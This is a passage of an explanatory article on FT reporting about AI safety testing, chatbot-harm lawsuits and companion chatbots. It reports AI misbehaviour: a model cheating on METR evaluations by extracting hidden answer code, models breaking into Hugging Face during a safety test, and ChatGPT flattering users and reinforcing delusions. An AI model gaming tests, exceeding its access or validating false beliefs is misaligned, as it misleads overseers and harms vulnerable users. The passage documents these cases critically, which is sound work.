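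OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster, that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that it had tested its models and reduced the risk of catastrophe. It also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

With this defence, OpenAI came close to conceding the main claim, since it was explaining why less time was enough. It's a good answer for some tests, because a computer can put 10,000 prepared questions to a model overnight. Automation helps much less when a biologist is trying to think of a misuse that nobody has listed. The lack of a standard also doesn't excuse OpenAI for dropping a test it had promised.

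The comparison with GPT-4 makes the critics' case look slightly stronger than it is. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, and by 2025 testers had two more years of experience and ready-made tests. Testers also tend to want more time, whatever they are testing. But eight sources is a lot for a story like this, and experience alone can't explain why testing time fell from six months to under a week.

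### What later evidence showed

On-the-record support came within days from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR had tested o3 for OpenAI before its release, and wrote that it did so "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. It expected that more effort would have produced better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's results were therefore a minimum for what o3 could do, while a safety test needs an estimate closer to the maximum.

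OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework the same week. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Asked about the FT story, a company spokesperson pointed to the new framework, which did little to address the complaint about time.

The evidence on checkpoints is more favorable to OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. If so, outside assessors did see the finished model, though OpenAI's answer doesn't specify how many days they had with it.

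OpenAI also did some of the missing fine-tuning. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible and asked outside experts to review the method over several weeks. The experts' comments led to changes, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This was an improvement, but it covered a model that criminals could fine-tune at home, where the need for such a test was most obvious.

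The same post includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with testers, who have to sign non-disclosure agreements and get written approval before publishing work based on unreleased models. OpenAI said it reviewed their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. The contract terms may help explain why the people who complained to the FT did so anonymously.

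### Testing time in 2026

In July 2026, more than a year after the FT story, some testers told Axios they were still getting days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They said they often shared one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

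Time is no longer the only difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it had better access than testers used to get, including a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

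- about 11 hours if they counted as failures
- about 71 hours if METR threw them out, with a margin of error running from 13 hours to 11,400
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. An extra month would have let METR run more tasks, but it wouldn't have settled how to score a model that cheats. METR also warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions.

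Some testers now want to start much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests, before release. This had just happened at OpenAI, whose models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, far longer than the o3 testers had. The assessors can examine training data and checkpoints as well as a nearly finished product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they were getting less access than employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had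 promised in September that they would get the same. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unflattering.

Governments have mostly relied on requests. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If those auditors can start work while a model is still in training, it will matter less that the final tests last only days.

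## Reporting and public views on chatbot harm and AI safety, 2025 to 2026

By the autumn of 2025 the FT was also covering claims that chatbots already on the market had harmed people. On 22 October it reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the family of Adam Raine for a list of everyone who attended his memorial. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

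Criddle's byline is unconfirmed, as it is for the FT's April story on OpenAI's safety tests, but she covered the case in a podcast four months later.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

OpenAI's lawyers also wanted photographs, videos, eulogies, invitations and guestbooks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*. The family's lawyers called the request "unusual" and "intentional harassment", and suspected that OpenAI would subpoena everyone in Adam's life.

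OpenAI gave no public reason for the request. In a statement that day, quoted by Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed*, it offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and listed safeguards such as crisis hotlines and parental controls. OpenAI was responding to new claims in the lawsuit and didn't mention the memorial. The request may have had an ordinary legal purpose, since a company accused of causing a death will look for other causes, and mourners knew the person who died. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of Adam's friends, teachers and doctors without asking for the eulogies.

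Adam's parents had sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. Their amended complaint accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) explained in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. It relies on changes to OpenAI's written instructions for its models:

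- In July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm at all.
- In May 2024, just before the release of the model GPT-4o, OpenAI told it not to "change or quit the conversation", and also not to encourage or enable self-harm.
- In February 2025, a new list of banned content left out self-harm, though the rule against encouraging it remained.

The 2024 rules don't quite contradict each other, though Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, said they did. A crisis helpline follows both when it keeps a caller talking and steers them towards help. Doing so takes judgement, and the family says ChatGPT instead discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents.

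The family also says that Adam's use soared after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April. The share about self-harm rose from 1.6% to 17%, which means such chats went from less than one a day to about 50. At that rate, OpenAI had plenty of chances to notice. The timing fits the family's case but doesn't prove it, since a teenager whose distress was getting worse might have written more under any rules.

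Edelson added that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months so it could beat Google. Testers of a later model had made a similar complaint to the FT that April.

Many similar lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe, and lawyers for private plaintiffs filed four more cases in San Francisco. California courts have combined many of the earlier private suits into one proceeding. Whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible for such deaths is still undecided, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows.

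### Falling in love with a chatbot

Criddle presented *Artificial intimacy*, a six-part season of the FT podcast *Tech Tonic* that ran from 11 February to 18 March 2026. She shared the reporting and writing with the producers, Persis Love and Edwin Lane. Her question for the season, given in the trailer, was "What role, if any, should AI play in our emotional lives?"

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that. The first episode is about whether someone can fall in love with one. Calder Quinn, a Canadian warehouse worker in his fifties who uses a pseudonym, first used ChatGPT to ask about the size of a fridge. Three months later he had named it Sara and felt he was falling in love. The relationship became sexual, and when the sessions became daily he limited them to Tuesdays. His wife, Amelia, gave him her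 blessing because he seemed happier and she feared his depression would return.

Alaina Winters, a retired communication professor whose spouse had died, chose an AI husband on Replika, a companionship app. She thinks people could practise difficult conversations, including break-ups, with an AI.

Giada Pistilli, a philosopher at the French AI company Mistral, told Criddle that ChatGPT's memory encourages attachment. If a user mentions a sick parent on Monday and the chatbot asks about the parent on Thursday, the exchange starts to feel private. Pistilli also said that chatbots flatter people and ask questions to keep them on the app. OpenAI denied this, saying its goal was to be helpful, not to hold people's attention.

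Pistilli had expected isolated people to be the most susceptible but found that it could happen to almost anyone. She thought the feelings were real but wasn't sure the relationship was equal to one between two people. Quinn had become less sure too, and by the end he said that perhaps he loved the *idea* of Sara.

Criddle didn't condemn any of them, but a remark by Amelia gave her pause. Amelia, who has a husband and three children, said she would like a companion of her own to discuss ideas with. Criddle thought that kind of loneliness was common.

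### Delusions and flattery

The second episode is about why the same kind of conversation can go badly wrong. Micky Small, an aspiring screenwriter, spent about two months talking to ChatGPT for hours a day. It told her that she had lived many past lives and would meet her soulmate in a Los Angeles bookshop at 3.14pm on 24 May 2025, but when she went, nobody came to meet her.

Paul Hebert, who had built websites in the 1990s, wanted help sorting 900 emails for a legal case. ChatGPT kept losing his data, and when he asked why, it eventually told him that OpenAI saw him as a threat and was watching him. Then someone else collected his takeaway pizza, and ChatGPT called it a deliberate warning. Hebert stayed away from his windows and wrote to OpenAI begging it not to hurt his dogs. He waited a month for a reply. Criddle judged that he had probably experienced a delusion reinforced by hours of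 conversation.

Small had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the story was true, and it had promised her that it was. Another user, Alan Brooks, believed he had invented a new form of mathematics and asked whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," it replied. Users therefore can't check a delusion by asking the chatbot, because the reply comes from the same system that produced the delusion.

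Steven Adler, who researched safety at OpenAI until 2024, blamed sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He told the Financial Times that developers can nudge a model's personality but have no single control that reliably changes it. Training a model to be more flattering may also make it less truthful.

Adler also said that OpenAI had built tools to detect when a model was validating a user too much or telling them they were unique. When he ran the tools on the transcript of a user who had suffered delusions, they raised alarms constantly. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had never put them into practice.

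OpenAI replied that it tested every model for sycophancy before release, that GPT-5 was better at recognising distress, and that it was retiring GPT-4o, the model most associated with delusions. This partly answers Adler, who had also said that proper testing should have caught an overly agreeable update the company withdrew in 2025. The reply doesn't explain why nobody was using the tools on live conversations, if Adler was right about that. He had left the company by then and couldn't be certain.

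The tools' false alarm rate also matters. If they wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary conversations, OpenAI would have 10,000 false alarms. That would be a serious problem if a person had to review each one, but not if an alarm only made the chatbot less agreeable or had it suggest a break.

### Teenagers and Character.ai

In the third episode, Criddle asks whether chatbots can ever be safe for children. Megan Garcia's son Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. For months he had been in what Garcia describes as a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters. The chatbot was based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia believes it groomed him. She sued the company in October 2024, and it has since agreed in principle to settle with her and other families.

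Aria, who joined the app at 13, told Criddle that she had spent up to four hours a day on it and once lied to her family on holiday so that she could stay behind and use it. Its characters made sexual advances that frightened her. Criddle had also tried the app, as an adult, and every character she tested seemed to have a sexual slant.

Karandeep Anand became Character.ai's chief executive in June 2025, after both deaths. He told Criddle that conversations become harder to keep safe as they get longer, so the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. They can still use its other features.

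Criddle asked Anand why companies had released such products before anyone understood their effects. He compared them to Google's search engine and YouTube, which weren't perfect on their first day either. He said companies release a technology, watch how people use it and quickly add limits. He also said that Character.ai couldn't spend nearly as much on safety as Google or OpenAI.

The comparison is weak. A poor search result usually wastes a few seconds, while Garcia's complaint was about a product that had role-played as her son's girlfriend for months. A small safety budget is also a reason to release less, especially to children. Criddle's commentary was gentler. She noted that Anand hadn't been there at the launch, but said his answer showed how Silicon Valley thinks, with companies sometimes adding safety features only after the damage is done.

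Criddle said that social media, her old beat, provokes emotion through what people see as they scroll, but a chatbot takes an active part, which makes the connection feel more profound, especially to teenagers. This is plausible, and it suggests a different danger from the one in *The Instagram Effect*, where software chose which of other people's posts to show. But she based this comparison on her reporting, not on a study.

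The episode's one statistic comes from a survey in which 19% of American high school students said that they *or someone they knew* had had a romance with a chatbot. The share who had one themselves could be much lower. If one pupil in a class of 25 has had such a romance and tells four classmates, five pupils, or 20% of the class, can truthfully say yes.

### Therapy, robots and AI after death

Three more episodes followed. The fourth is about whether chatbots that imitate empathy are ready to replace therapists. Kirsty, who felt trapped in a tense and sometimes violent marriage, asked ChatGPT for advice, and it replied that the relationship might be abusive. The Financial Times called the episode "The AI therapist that ended a marriage", which sounds like an accusation. If there was violence, the chatbot's answer may well have been right, but it was based only on Kirsty's account.

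The fifth episode is about officials who are trying out AI companions for lonely older people. Tony Niemiec, a widower who used to go days without speaking to anyone, now has ElliQ, a robot that chats, plays games and reminds him to eat. Criddle asks whether machines can replace human company and whether society is handing the care of marginalised people to robots. Her guests include Greg Olsen, who runs New York State's Office for the Aging, and Caroline Green, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford.

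In the last episode, Michael Bommer makes an AI version of himself before he dies, and Dorian Mister tries to save his AI wife from a ChatGPT update. The Financial Times asked whether AI companies should "have the power to decide if chatbots live or die". Retiring a model, the remedy OpenAI offered in the second episode, may protect people like Hebert, but someone who considers a chatbot their spouse may grieve its loss.

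### Criddle and Thornhill on Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Criddle was a guest on Tech Tonic as it covered AI companies. She and John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, discussed Anthropic with the host, Murad Ahmed, in Financial Times' *AI Labs* (2026). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety, and Ahmed asked whether they were really "the good guys".

Criddle thought Anthropic's safety work was real, citing the testing and research it publishes and its idealistic employees, who rarely leave and often give part of their salaries to charity. But she doubted that all of the work would survive commercial success. Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $100mn in 2023 to nearly $10bn in 2025. Her example was model welfare, research into whether AI models have experiences that matter morally, such as distress. She asked whether such experimental work would remain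 a priority while the company rushed to meet demand.

Criddle described a paper that found models seemed unhappy when asked to help with a cyber attack and happier doing creative writing. As she explained it, the idea behind such research is that if there is even a slight chance that powerful models could come to resent people for overworking them, it would be better if they liked us. She called this hypothetical. This is an argument for protecting people, but if models can suffer, their distress would matter even if they could never do anything about it.

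Criddle's sharpest criticism concerned Mythos, a model Anthropic had meant for general release. In testing, the company found it was very good at spotting software flaws and writing exploits, the code or techniques that let an attacker use a flaw. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so they could fix their systems first.

Criddle said this showed that Anthropic was willing to release software that might not be entirely safe. She doubted that the company could keep Mythos out of the wrong hands, because Bloomberg had found that a group outside the programme had gained access to it. She called sharing the model to fix flaws "a really nice idea" but "maybe after the fact", because attackers were already using AI, including Anthropic's earlier products.

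The point about access is strong, since the plan depended on controlling who had the model. "After the fact" is only partly fair. Criddle had said earlier in the episode that many models could already find flaws and that the significant advance was in writing exploits. The partners did get a head start against that new ability, provided nobody else had the model.

Thornhill focused more on money and power than on the details of the release. He believed Anthropic had started with a noble purpose, but each new investor would push it to become a normal company. He also credited it with holding out against the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to domestic mass surveillance and to weapons that kill without human control, and the government declared it a supply chain risk. Thornhill added that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not a pacifist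 and was hawkish on China.

Amodei had told Thornhill in an interview that it would be too dangerous for any one company or government to control a model like Mythos alone, and that he hoped sharing it with partners could become an example of how to govern AI. Anthropic's position addresses the charge that it was usurping the role of the state better than it addresses Criddle's worry that the sharing itself might fail.

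### The charge of free marketing

FT readers had been complaining in the comments that the paper's stories about Mythos made it part of Anthropic's marketing arm. In the episode, one of the speakers, apparently Ahmed, replied that many people were wondering what the model would do to cyber defences, and that they needed to prepare if the threat was real.

That is a good reason to cover Mythos, but it doesn't show that the coverage was sceptical enough. Criddle's comments are a better defence of the coverage. Before Ahmed raised the complaint, Criddle had said that cynics saw the warnings as a ploy to sell the product, and that Anthropic's previous, publicly available model could do much of the same work. Thornhill had asked Amodei about the claim that the warnings were marketing, and Amodei laughed. Thornhill thought that frightening people would be an odd way to sell something.

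### Mythos and Criddle's work since May

Anthropic followed the limited release with a public release of a Mythos-class model on 9 June, and by 14 June the White House had shut Mythos down after a warning from Amazon, according to headlines collected on Fortune's *Beatrice Nolan* page. In November, Mowshowitz reviewed the safety report for a newer version, Mythos 5.2.

Criddle returned to the podcast with her colleague Hannah Murphy for the fifth and last episode of the AI Labs season. They discussed Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to turn Meta into an AI company at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether consumers would want the "personal superintelligence" he was promising. The episode probably came out in early June, since episodes were weekly and the World Cup was under way when the next season was announced. Other people presented the later episodes on sport and the recordings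 from the FT's festival in September.

Criddle's most recent confirmed job is as a reporter in San Francisco covering AI for the Financial Times, according to the newspaper's notes to the Anthropic episode.
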